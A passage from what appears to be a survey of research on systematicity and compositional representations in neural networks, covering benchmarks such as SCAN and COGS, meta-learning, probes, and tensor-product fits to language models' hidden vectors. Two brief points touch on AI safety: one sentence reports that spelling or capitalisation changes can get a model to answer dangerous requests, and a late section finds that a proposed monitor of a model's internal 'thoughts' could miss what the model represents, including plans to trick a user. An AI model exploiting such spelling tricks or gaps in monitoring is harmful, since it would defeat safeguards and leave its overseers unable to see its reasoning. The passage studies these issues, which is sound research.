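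But a decoder shows only that the information is there. Chalmers used the reconstructor to read the output of his second network, which ran without it. We can describe that network as moving "Michael" to the front and adding "is" and "by". This description correctly predicts the output for every sentence he tested, but the network may have no internal step that corresponds to moving "Michael". A more hopeful view of transformers, proposed in a philosophy talk announced by the Australian National University, is that attention lets them combine vectors through a fuzzy form of variable binding. We could then explain their behaviour by compositional operations even though they don't concatenate symbols.

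A symbolic description may be good enough, within limits, for someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs. The grammar that generated Elman's sentences predicts his network's outputs well when the sentences are short. It predicts them less well after about three levels of embedding, and a reader could not infer this limit from the grammar alone.

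## Tests of systematic behaviour in trained networks

Hadley objected that the early networks were tested on sentences that were barely new, because the training sentences had already put nearly every word in nearly every position. To avoid this problem, researchers can write a small grammar that generates every possible input with its correct output, choose some combinations to leave out of training, and test the trained network on those.

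Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state that a test of systematic behaviour must use only parts and rules that occurred in training, in combinations that did not. For example, a network might learn to carry out "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and then be tested on "jump twice and turn left". It has practised "jump twice", "turn left" and "and", so we can't blame a wrong answer on an unfamiliar word or rule.

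### SCAN, COGS and PCFG SET

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, the best-known test of this kind, in 2018. A network must translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The grammar has 13 words and generates 20,910 commands. Recurrent networks were almost perfect when Lake and Baroni chose the test commands at random. They did very badly when the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, or when a word that had appeared only on its own in training was combined with other words.

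Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, apply Hadley's levels to SCAN. They suspect that training on a random selection of commands tests only weak systematicity, because even a training set with just 2% of the commands includes each command without a conjunction about eight times on average. Showing a word only on its own during training is meant to test strong systematicity, though without recursion.

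COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, tests whether models can translate English sentences into logical formulas that represent their meaning. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" describes an eating event, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. In some test sentences, the object is a noun that appeared only as a subject in training. Others nest clauses more deeply than the training sentences did.

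Hupkes and colleagues thought that one task could not cover everything people mean by compositionality, so they designed five separate tests. Their artificial language, PCFG SET, describes operations on strings of letters. In "echo remove_first D K , E F", for example, "remove_first" drops D K and "echo" repeats the last letter of what remains, which gives E F F. A transformer scored as follows:

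| Test | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Correct answers on randomly chosen inputs | 92% |
| Systematicity | Correct answers when two operations come together for the first time | 72% |
| Productivity | Correct answers on inputs with more operations than any in training | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Same output after replacing an operation with a synonym | 90–98% |
| Localism | Same output when the model has to process the inner parts first | 54% |
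| Overgeneralisation | Applying a general rule to training examples that break it | 88% |

The localism test is closest to the definition of compositionality, in which the rest of a calculation uses only the value of each part. Hupkes and colleagues made the transformer process the inner parts of an input separately before the whole, and its output changed in almost half of cases. This suggests the transformer often reached its answers without working out the parts first.

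### How recent models score

Fu and Liu fine-tuned two language models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, on several of these benchmarks. Both scored between 81% and 84% on COGS. On SCAN, they correctly handled 69–79% of new combinations with "turn left", but only 12–23% of the commands that needed longer outputs.

Part of the difference came from the training method. Llama answered 12% of the longer commands correctly after learning to imitate correct answers token by token, and 23% after further training that rewarded complete answers. When the models trained only by imitation made mistakes, they often reproduced a pattern that was common in training. When Fu and Liu let the models try each question several times, however, models trained either way found a correct answer about equally often. The rewards therefore seem mostly to have made the models more likely to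 give correct answers they could already produce. These models are small by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's strongest models can do.

Networks designed for compositional generalization do much better. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes one that scores 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars rather than on SCAN itself. Ordinary transformers trained on SCAN still failed on longer outputs and new templates. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many methods with near-perfect scores need either extra training data or drastic changes to the architecture that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks.

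Large language models are also hard to test because outsiders don't know what text the models were trained on, so they can't tell which combinations are new to the models. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to models they have trained themselves. Another option is to invent a language.

### Lake and Baroni's invented language

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, made up words whose meanings are coloured discs. Four of the words name a colour, such as "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. Three others are functions:

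- "Fep" repeats the disc before it three times, so "dax fep" means red red red.
- "Blicket" puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it, so "wif blicket dax" means green red green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of whatever comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue red.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one first works out that "wif blicket dax" means green red green. "Kiki" then puts the blue disc in front, which gives blue green red green.

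Twenty-five people learned the language from 14 examples, then interpreted ten new instructions. One colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN. The examples stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. A random guess by someone who knew the answer had two discs would be right 2.8% of the time. About a quarter of the errors translated each word into a single disc, as if "fep" were another colour.

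A transformer that trained only on the same 14 examples got none of the new instructions right in any of ten runs. Lake and Baroni therefore used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The procedure went as follows:

1. A program invents a language by assigning colours to four words at random and making up rules for three others.
2. It generates 14 study examples and ten queries in that language.
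3. The network receives a query together with all the study examples, as one long input, and produces a sequence of discs.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the target answer more likely, and the process repeats with another language.

Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 languages, in which the same words had different meanings. The network could not do well by memorising what "dax" means, so it had to infer the meaning from the examples each time. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on the language they had taught to people, which they had kept out of training.

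They also wanted the network to make human-like mistakes. In about 20% of cases, they replaced the correct target with one that translated word by word or misapplied a rule. When they sampled answers from the trained network, the results were close to the human ones:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
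| Share of errors that translated word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

When the network instead gave its single most likely answer each time, its best run was 100% correct and the average over ten runs was 92.9%. Lake and Baroni also tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models available. It got 58% right when the examples were ordered from shortest to longest and 14% when they were in random order.

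The method also worked on parts of SCAN and COGS. Lake and Baroni changed what the words meant between training tasks, as they had with the invented languages. The error rate on new commands with "jump" was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. But the network got all of SCAN's longer outputs wrong and failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni regard these as tests of productivity, which they treat as largely separate from systematicity.

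Lake and Baroni (2023) write that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge", because a standard network can be as systematic as people if it practises combining parts. They don't think children learn by practising on thousands of artificial languages, but suggest that children may become more systematic through practice and incentives. They acknowledge that their network can't automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised, and that they have not tested it on the full complexity of natural language.

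The network's similarity to people is weaker evidence than it looks, because training supplied both the rate and the main types of error. Lake and Baroni also tested a symbolic model that has the correct rules built in and sometimes makes the same types of mistake, and it predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. In a second experiment, 29 participants guessed what invented instructions meant without seeing any examples. The network predicted these guesses better, but only after training on other participants' guesses. The main experiment therefore shows that a network can match people on this task, but not whether people or the network solve it with symbols.

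Further work supports the general idea that practice helps. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a meta-trained network that correctly handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples. Like people, the network also learned better when examples of the same kind came in blocks.

### Where the trained network fails

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of Lake and Baroni's network that had seemed perfectly systematic. They kept the study examples, generated 100 random instructions, and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the instructions right under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

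Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one instruction from the middle group. With English words in place of the invented ones, and yellow as the colour that the examples showed only on its own, one version reads "red surround yellow after yellow thrice". The correct answer is three yellow discs followed by red, yellow, red. The network got this instruction right 46% of the time across all the colour assignments, but it succeeded on "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", which Lake and Baroni had included in their test. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". Lake and Baroni's version was also an easy test of word order, because the answer is six yellow discs, which look the same in any order.

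Accuracy on the new instruction depended heavily on which colour the examples withheld: it was 62% for green and 16% for yellow. The colours are arbitrary labels, so a network that applied one rule to any colour should do equally well with all of them. Lake suggested privately that the order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised overall accuracy to 64%, but it was still only 41% for yellow, compared with 76% for red. Goodale and Mascarenhas count the effect of shuffling as another failure of systematicity, since the order of the examples does not affect what the words mean.

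The network also failed on rules that differed only slightly from those it had practised. Every function in training produced between two and eight discs. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "thrice" to mean "nine times" or "once", the network could not apply the new rule. It even failed to copy answers from the study examples when they followed such a rule. It may have failed on "nine times" simply because it had never produced so long an answer, but that doesn't explain the failure on "once", since it had often produced a single disc in response to a colour word. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules of length four. It could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had practised shorter and longer rules.

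Lake and Baroni reported more than 99% accuracy on 26 rules that never occurred in training, but all of those rules had a length of eight, which is within the practised range. They say that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks as a whole, even if the particular instructions are new, which fits both results. The network also can't be given Evans's test for telling a rule from a list, which was to teach someone a new name, because it can only give new meanings to the eight words it already has.

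A separate critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), questions how new the test languages were. The researchers examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check progress during training. They found that 179 of them, if we ignore the specific words and colours, use a combination of functions that also occurs in the 100,000 training languages. The network could therefore have memorised patterns of rules and used the examples only to fill in the words.

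On three of these languages, the network's accuracy was only 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst case, it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but several other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so a careful reader could have worked out that the two words differed. Woydt and colleagues seem to have tested the version that Lake and Baroni trained to make human-like errors, so some mistakes were to be expected. But the errors it was trained to make were word-by-word translations and reversed arguments, not confusions between two functions.

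People got about a fifth of Lake and Baroni's instructions wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on their new instructions, but they strongly suspect that people would do better than the network. This is plausible at least for the lengths, because it is hard to imagine someone who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times".

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take a more general position in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They accept that networks are still less compositional than people but say that the gap is "smaller than ever before". They mention that large language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in training. They also admit that changes in capitalisation or spelling can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request.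 They think we should hold networks to the same standard as people, whose knowledge of the world also interferes with their judgements of logical validity.

This is a good reason not to demand perfect scores. But human error excuses a network's errors only if we have some reason to think that people make similar ones, and nobody has shown that people find a rule harder to apply to yellow than to green.

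### Why a perfect score would not be enough

These tests all measure behavioural systematicity, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about representations. Vegner and colleagues say that researchers who claim to answer that argument often overlook this difference, which they liken to the difference between competence and performance. Reusable internal codes are a competence, and correct answers are only evidence of it.

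Success on a test is weaker evidence of systematic behaviour if the task can be solved in another way. In one experiment, animals saw a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and had to choose another pair with the same relation between its members. Success suggested that they grasped "same" and "different", but later work found that some animals were responding to how much variety there was in a set of items, without comparing relations. The SCAN benchmark has a similar weakness, since researchers found that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without structured representations.

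A perfect score on a test with no such shortcuts would show what one network does, but we would still need to know what makes such networks systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed for such a network, but they wanted to know why minds with gaps don't occur. Perfect behaviour doesn't answer that question, as Goodale and Mascarenhas's four-sentence language illustrates.

Lake and Baroni offer part of an answer, which their critics tend to undervalue. Training on languages whose words keep changing favours networks that can recombine parts, whereas ordinary training on a fixed set of sentences may not. But, like the appeal to evolution, this explanation is incomplete without an account of the mechanism that the training produces. Here the mechanism also seems unreliable, given the failures on new lengths and colours. Woydt and colleagues point out that a training method that reliably produced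 compositional networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single such network would not.

Low scores can also mislead. ReCOGS, a later version of COGS, changes the notation of the logical formulas but not their meaning. The same models did much better on new sentence structures with the new notation, so some of their earlier errors were not failures to understand the sentences. A model could also score low because one component has reusable codes but a later component doesn't use them systematically.

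How quickly a network learns is also evidence of whether it is systematic. Suppose a sentence has three positions and ten possible words for each, which gives 30 words and 1,000 sentences. Adding a fourth position with ten more words gives 40 words and 10,000 sentences. The training a systematic learner needs should grow with the number of words, while the training needed by a learner that treats each sentence separately grows with the number of sentences. Vegner and colleagues cite a study of image generators in which the training needed for a new combination grew exponentially with the number of features that set it apart from familiar ones, as we would expect from an unsystematic learner.

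Vegner and colleagues say that a network would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge if it behaved systematically on a valid test without having systematic representations. To find such a network, researchers would have to measure its representations separately from its answers. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) proposes one such measure, which estimates how well a model's internal representations preserve compositional structure.

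### A test of negation

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both the behaviour and the representations of two small language models, GPT-J-6B from 2021 and the more recent Qwen3-4B. They gave each model ten worked examples, then had it find the negating word in a new sentence or identify its scope, the part of the sentence that the word affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often".

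A model that recognises the scope should be able to indicate it in more than one way. Yanaka and Yamamoto therefore asked for it in four formats, and compared the models with simple heuristics:

| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
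| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token as inside or outside | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Qwen3-4B copied the whole scope of the negation correctly in 76% of cases but gave its last word correctly in only 33%, even though a correct copy includes the last word. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that people don't have gaps like this between closely related abilities. The zeros on the token-marking task are harder to interpret, because that task also requires producing a list of exactly the right length. Neither model beat the heuristic at finding the negating word, so their moderate scores on that task are not evidence of a general grasp of negation.

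Yanaka and Yamamoto used function vectors to test representations. They recorded the output of certain attention heads while a model read the worked examples, averaged it over many prompts, and added the result to the model's hidden vector for a new sentence without examples. If the model then performs the task, the vector contains a reusable code for it. They used only sentences that the model had handled correctly with examples. Adding the vector led GPT-J-6B to find the negating word in up to about 90% of cases, and Qwen3-4B in up to about 80%. For identifying the scope, function vectors and a related kind of vector worked in 0% to 50% of cases, depending on the model and the format.

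Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that a vector that made a model perform a task on any input would be a kind of representational systematicity. Such a vector would be closer to a rule than to a constituent. A vector that makes a model check any sentence for "not" is reusable, but that doesn't show that the model represents "the cat" the same way in "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat".

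## Finding compositional structure inside trained models

To find constituents in a trained network, researchers have to study how its hidden vectors change from one sentence to the next. Since nobody designed the network's encoding, they also have to work out how to decode it. Most of their methods started with single concepts, such as which piece is on a given square of a game board.

### Probes, interventions and features

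A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a hidden vector h. It computes a score for each possible answer,

scores = Wh + b

and training adjusts W and b on examples with known answers, while the network itself stays fixed.

OthelloGPT, a well-known example, is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts. Its input is only a list of moves, such as D3 and E3, with no description of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether the square was empty, held a piece of the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. The probes were 99% accurate.

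A probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal interventions, in which they edit the model's internal state and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Lee and colleagues edited OthelloGPT's hidden vector by adding the direction that represents a different piece on a given square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once.

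Another kind of intervention, activation patching, copies part of the model's state from its run on one input into its run on another. Given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "actor". If copying in one hidden vector from a run on the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor" makes the model continue with "linguist", that vector carries the information about who the first sentence's subject is.

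Researchers who use a probe must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. McCoy and colleagues mention a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening this feature made a language model repeatedly bring up the bridge.

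### Concepts as added directions

These methods fit well with the linear representation hypothesis. In one common version, a network encodes each concept as a vector, and the hidden vector is their sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

People use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims, which *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates. The weakest is that a linear probe can distinguish the values of a concept. A stronger claim is that each concept has a consistent direction, so that adding the same vector always changes the concept in the same way. A third is that the vectors of simple concepts add up to those of complex ones. A successful probe supports only the weakest claim, because two groups of vectors can lie on opposite sides of a boundary without any single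 vector leading from one to the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), such claims are well defined only when the model, the place in that model, the definition of the feature and the dataset are specified.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, although directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

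Even where the hypothesis is true, a plain sum of word vectors loses word order. A network could solve this with a separate vector for every pair of word and position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. This code would resemble Hinton's feature John-as-agent, and its two vectors for cats need not have anything in common. A tensor product representation instead uses the same vector for cats in both bindings, so it has a constituent for cats. Both codes add up one vector per pair, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside.

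### Fitting tensor products to a network

McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to test whether a network's hidden vectors are tensor products in disguise. Take a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns the list Q M Z into a single hidden vector, from which its decoder produces Z M Q. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters and the roles are their positions.
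2. Give every filler a vector f and every role a vector r, and represent each list as W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.
3. Adjust the f's, the r's, W and b until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's hidden vectors.
4. For new lists, give the decoder the fitted vector in place of the real one, and count how often it still gets the whole answer right.

W and b let the equation fit networks that store a tensor product in stretched, rotated or compressed form. If the decoder still works when given the equation's output, the equation can replace the entire encoder.

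The equation is restrictive. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the fitted vectors must satisfy

QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. Nothing about a neural network forces its vectors to obey this.

The researchers also have to guess the right roles. McCoy and colleagues compared five schemes, which treat the list Q M Z C as follows:

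| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| From the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| From both ends | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd and 2nd | 4th and 1st |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| No order | present | present | present | present |

They trained four types of network to copy lists, reverse them, or interleave them by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. With roles counted from both ends, the fitted vectors gave the right answer 97.3% of the time for the worst combination of network and task, and over 99% of the time for the other eleven. Fits that ignored order were poor. Roles based on neighbours always did worse than roles counted from both ends, even though there are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 counted from both ends, so the number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain why the latter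 did so well.

The best roles also depended on the task. Counting from the left generally worked better for copying, and counting from the right for reversing. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, roles without order also worked fairly well. Training therefore seems to make networks encode order mainly when the task requires it.

### Sentences in large language models

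A language model has a hidden vector for every token at every layer, so it's less obvious which vector represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop because the model has processed the whole sentence only once it reaches that token. They studied seven models with public weights, including Google's Gemma-3-27b, Meta's Llama-3.1-8b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b.

Each model had its own decoder, trained to reconstruct the text from the vector at the full stop. The decoders perfectly reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", and usually over 85% of word lists and over half of more complex sentences. Fitted vectors with the roles subject, verb and object worked just as well for the simple sentences. For the complex ones, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder had to produce a diagram of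 the sentence's grammar. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to record mostly word order.

For complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones it had trained on. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a noisy version of a symbolic structure, which the equation reproduces without the noise. But the equation computes its vector from the words of the sentence, so it may also restore words that the model's own vector had partly lost. A high score with fitted vectors can therefore overstate how much of the sentence the model's own vectors encode.

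These experiments also don't show that the language models use the structure, because it was the new decoder that read the vectors. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran GPT-OSS on fitted vectors while it performed six tasks:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out 7 + −6 * 3 |
| Syllogisms | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises |
| Code | Predict what a short Python function returns |
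| Passive | Turn an active sentence into a passive one |
| Tense | Put a past-tense sentence into the present |
| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes/no question |

They replaced the hidden vectors for the varying part of the input at all 25 layers and left those for the fixed instructions alone. The best fits came from assuming that each token's vector encodes the token itself and every token before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would encode "the", "spy" and "helped". Each role combined the position of the encoded word with the position of the current one, such as "subject noun, as recorded at the verb". GPT-OSS did almost as well with these vectors as with its own. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

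### Moving an adjective

If a hidden vector is a sum of bindings, we should be able to change one binding without changing the others. In the tense task, GPT-OSS might receive "The economists stopped the polite tourists". McCoy and colleagues subtracted the fitted vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model then usually answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits worked in 98.0% of cases for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases.

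In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, the mean success rate was 90.3%. Editing the vector at a word was usually enough to replace that word with another. Moving a word worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other tokens, so the model seems to spread information about structure over many positions.

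An edit that moves an adjective might simply change its place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

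Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but between different grammatical positions. If only word order mattered, the vector for one edit should work just as well on the other sentence. With prepositional phrases, these mismatched edits worked at most 7% of the time, compared with at least 94% for matched ones. With relative clauses, mismatched edits sometimes worked in over half of cases, so the encoding there seems to depend partly on grammatical position and partly on word order.

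McCoy and colleagues say that a mean of 0.903 supports Smolensky's view that networks are only approximately symbolic, since a true symbol system would presumably respond correctly every time. But the edits could also be imperfect because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the fit was inexact. The shortfall is evidence about the model only if no better description of that kind exists.

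### Shared parts or separate pairs

None of this rules out a pair code, in which GPT-OSS would have an unrelated vector for each combination of adjective and position. Subtracting one of these vectors and adding another would still move the adjective. DISCOVER can also fit such a code. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, each pair can have its own cell in the tensor product, and W can then map each cell to any vector.

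McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the equation. The fitting data might include C in other positions but never in third place. If the network combines all letters and positions in the same way, the vectors for C and third place should predict the missing binding, but if it has a pair code, the other pairs contain no information about the missing one.

Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the fit has never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. Without shared parts, the most we can hope for is that the decoder puts M, Q and W in the right places and guesses how to arrange the other three letters. There are 3! = 6 arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the baseline is

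1 / n!

which is 50% for two pairs but only 0.8% for five.

To check that the test works, McCoy and colleagues built two encoders with known codes. One used tensor products, and the other assigned a random vector to each pair. DISCOVER fitted both well when no pairs were withheld. When some were, it succeeded on the first encoder and failed completely on the second. Of these two results, only a good fit on withheld pairs is evidence of constituents.

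Nearly all the trained networks passed. The fits for the letter-list networks were well above the baseline when several pairs were missing, except for the transformer that interleaved lists. All seven language models passed at their middle layers, though some failed at the first layer. GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic.

The edits to numbers in arithmetic had worked very well, but in a preliminary test with two withheld pairs, the fit reached only 43%, below the 50% baseline. GPT-OSS may store "3 as the second number" and "3 as the third number" as largely separate items, or the equation may describe its numbers too crudely. Either way, successful edits don't show whether a model has a constituent for 3.

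Success on withheld pairs often depended on adding a penalty that discouraged the fit from using unnecessary dimensions. In preliminary tests on three language models with five withheld pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. The penalty gives the fit no information about the missing vectors and only discourages it from giving each pair its own cell. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength using different pairs from those in the final test.

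The evidence from OthelloGPT is independent but less decisive. Lee and colleagues replaced their separate probes with one vector for each square, one for each possible occupant, and a matrix that binds them. This also reached 99% accuracy, and edits based on it worked about as well as edits based on the separate probes. But choosing among three occupants requires only two independent numbers per square, or 128 for the whole board. A binding matrix with 64 rows and two columns can hold all 128, so it could reproduce any set of linear probes, whether or not they shared parts. The fit still worked with 52 rows, a reduction of less than a fifth. The fitted vectors for the squares are better evidence of sharing, because they formed a surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible. However, discs on neighbouring squares also tend to flip together, which could contribute to this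 pattern.

### Four methods from one equation

If hidden vectors have the form W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, several existing methods for interpreting networks should work, and Zhang and McCoy derive four of them.

**Analogies.** Take a network that reads lists of numbers. The lists 2 1 7 and 2 5 7 differ only in second place, so when we subtract one vector from the other, every other binding cancels:

⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩ = W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂)

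where r₂ is the role vector for second place. The difference between 3 5 0 and 3 1 0 is the same. Therefore ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ should equal ⟨2 5 7⟩. In trained networks, the nearest vector to this sum was the right one 99.2% of the time.

**Linear probes.** We can find out which word is the subject by undoing W and b, unbinding the subject role, and comparing the result with each word's vector. These steps are linear, so they combine into a single linear probe that needs no training of its own. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns a text into one vector, the constructed probe identified the subject in 99.7% of sentences, compared with 99.9% for a trained probe. For one recurrent network that reversed lists, the constructed probe identified the first number only 57.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for a trained probe.

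**Sparse autoencoders.** The same unbinding step gives a sparse autoencoder one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject", and that feature is active when the sentence contains the pair. Autoencoders built this way accounted for an average of 96% of the variation in the hidden vectors (R² = 0.96). Trained autoencoders usually did slightly better.

Replacing "linguist" with "actor" as the subject of a sentence should change the hidden vector by W((f_actor − f_linguist) ⊗ r_subject). Zhang and McCoy made this change directly, without running the model on the sentence with "actor". Across layers and positions in three language models, the effects correlated at over 0.999 with those of ordinary activation patching.

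The underlying fits varied in quality. On the number lists, the decoder gave the right answer from the fitted vector 99.97% of the time. On simple sentences, R² was at least 0.90 for models designed to turn text into a single vector, but between 0.64 and 0.74 for language models. In the worst case, the equation left more than a third of the variation unexplained. Some of this variation may not matter, since one recurrent network gave perfect answers from fitted vectors with an R² of 0.83.

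This is a simplification, because one fitted equation replaces several methods that researchers normally train or run separately. However, all four results would also follow from a pair code, in which unchanged pairs cancel in the same way. The fits for sentences also had enough dimensions to represent a pair code, with at least 128 for 82 words and four for three roles. Another experiment provides better evidence. Zhang and McCoy withheld pairs from the fitting data, and on lists that contained a withheld pair, the fitted vectors still gave the right answer 94% of the time on average and 82% in the worst case.

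### What the researchers supply

In these experiments people chose the fillers and roles, which was a large part of the analysis for GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues wrote a parser for each task, which assigned tokens to 1,130 roles in the passive task and 3,771 in the code task. The roles in arithmetic recorded which operators had already appeared and whether a number was negative. The parser therefore found much of the structure, and the fit showed that the model's vectors vary as the parser predicts. An earlier version of DISCOVER learned roles by itself, but they chose not to use it here because they wanted to study how models encode structure rather than discover which structure they encode.

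Several descriptions can also fit the same model. Roles counted from both ends contain all the information in roles counted from the left, so they will fit any network that uses the simpler scheme. Roles based only on word order did almost as well as grammatical ones on the three grammar tasks in GPT-OSS. The equation is also general enough to cover every major vector symbolic architecture, including Plate's compressed codes. A good fit therefore supports the claim that a model combines fillers with roles, but it doesn't identify the exact code or show how the model computes it. The model probably doesn't multiply fillers by roles the way Smolensky's grid of units does.

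The inputs were simple too. Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 nouns and five verbs. McCoy and colleagues used more varied sentences for most experiments, but they generated them from small grammars. For the withheld-pair test they usually used rigid templates, with good reason, since "doctor" as subject and "doctor" as second word are the same pair only if every sentence has the same form. They also point out that a short program could do all their tasks perfectly. Ordinary language involves idioms, vagueness and guesses about what the speaker means, and the role of each word is much less clear.

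It also matters which part of a model researchers examine. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied a small part of the hidden vector that other researchers had proposed using to monitor a model's unspoken thoughts. For each word in the vocabulary, a "lens" finds the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that word, so people can read this part of the vector as a list of words. But the list might be the same whether the model is planning to trick the user or the user is planning to trick the model.

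Dawlah and colleagues found that, in three language models with 12 to 27 billion weights, a linear probe could identify almost perfectly from the full hidden vector who had done what to whom. A probe on the readable part of the vector did worse than one on a random part of the same size. In two of the models, pushing the readable part in a certain direction could influence whom the model named as the agent. However, the effect depended no more on the person's actual role than the effect of control pushes did, so the push seems to have biased the answer without changing how the model bound people to roles. Removing the most active readable directions specifically damaged binding in only one model. A direction can therefore influence a model's answer about a role even if the model doesn't use it to work out the role. A monitor limited to the readable part could also miss a binding that the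 model represents.

### Compositional codes without compositional behaviour

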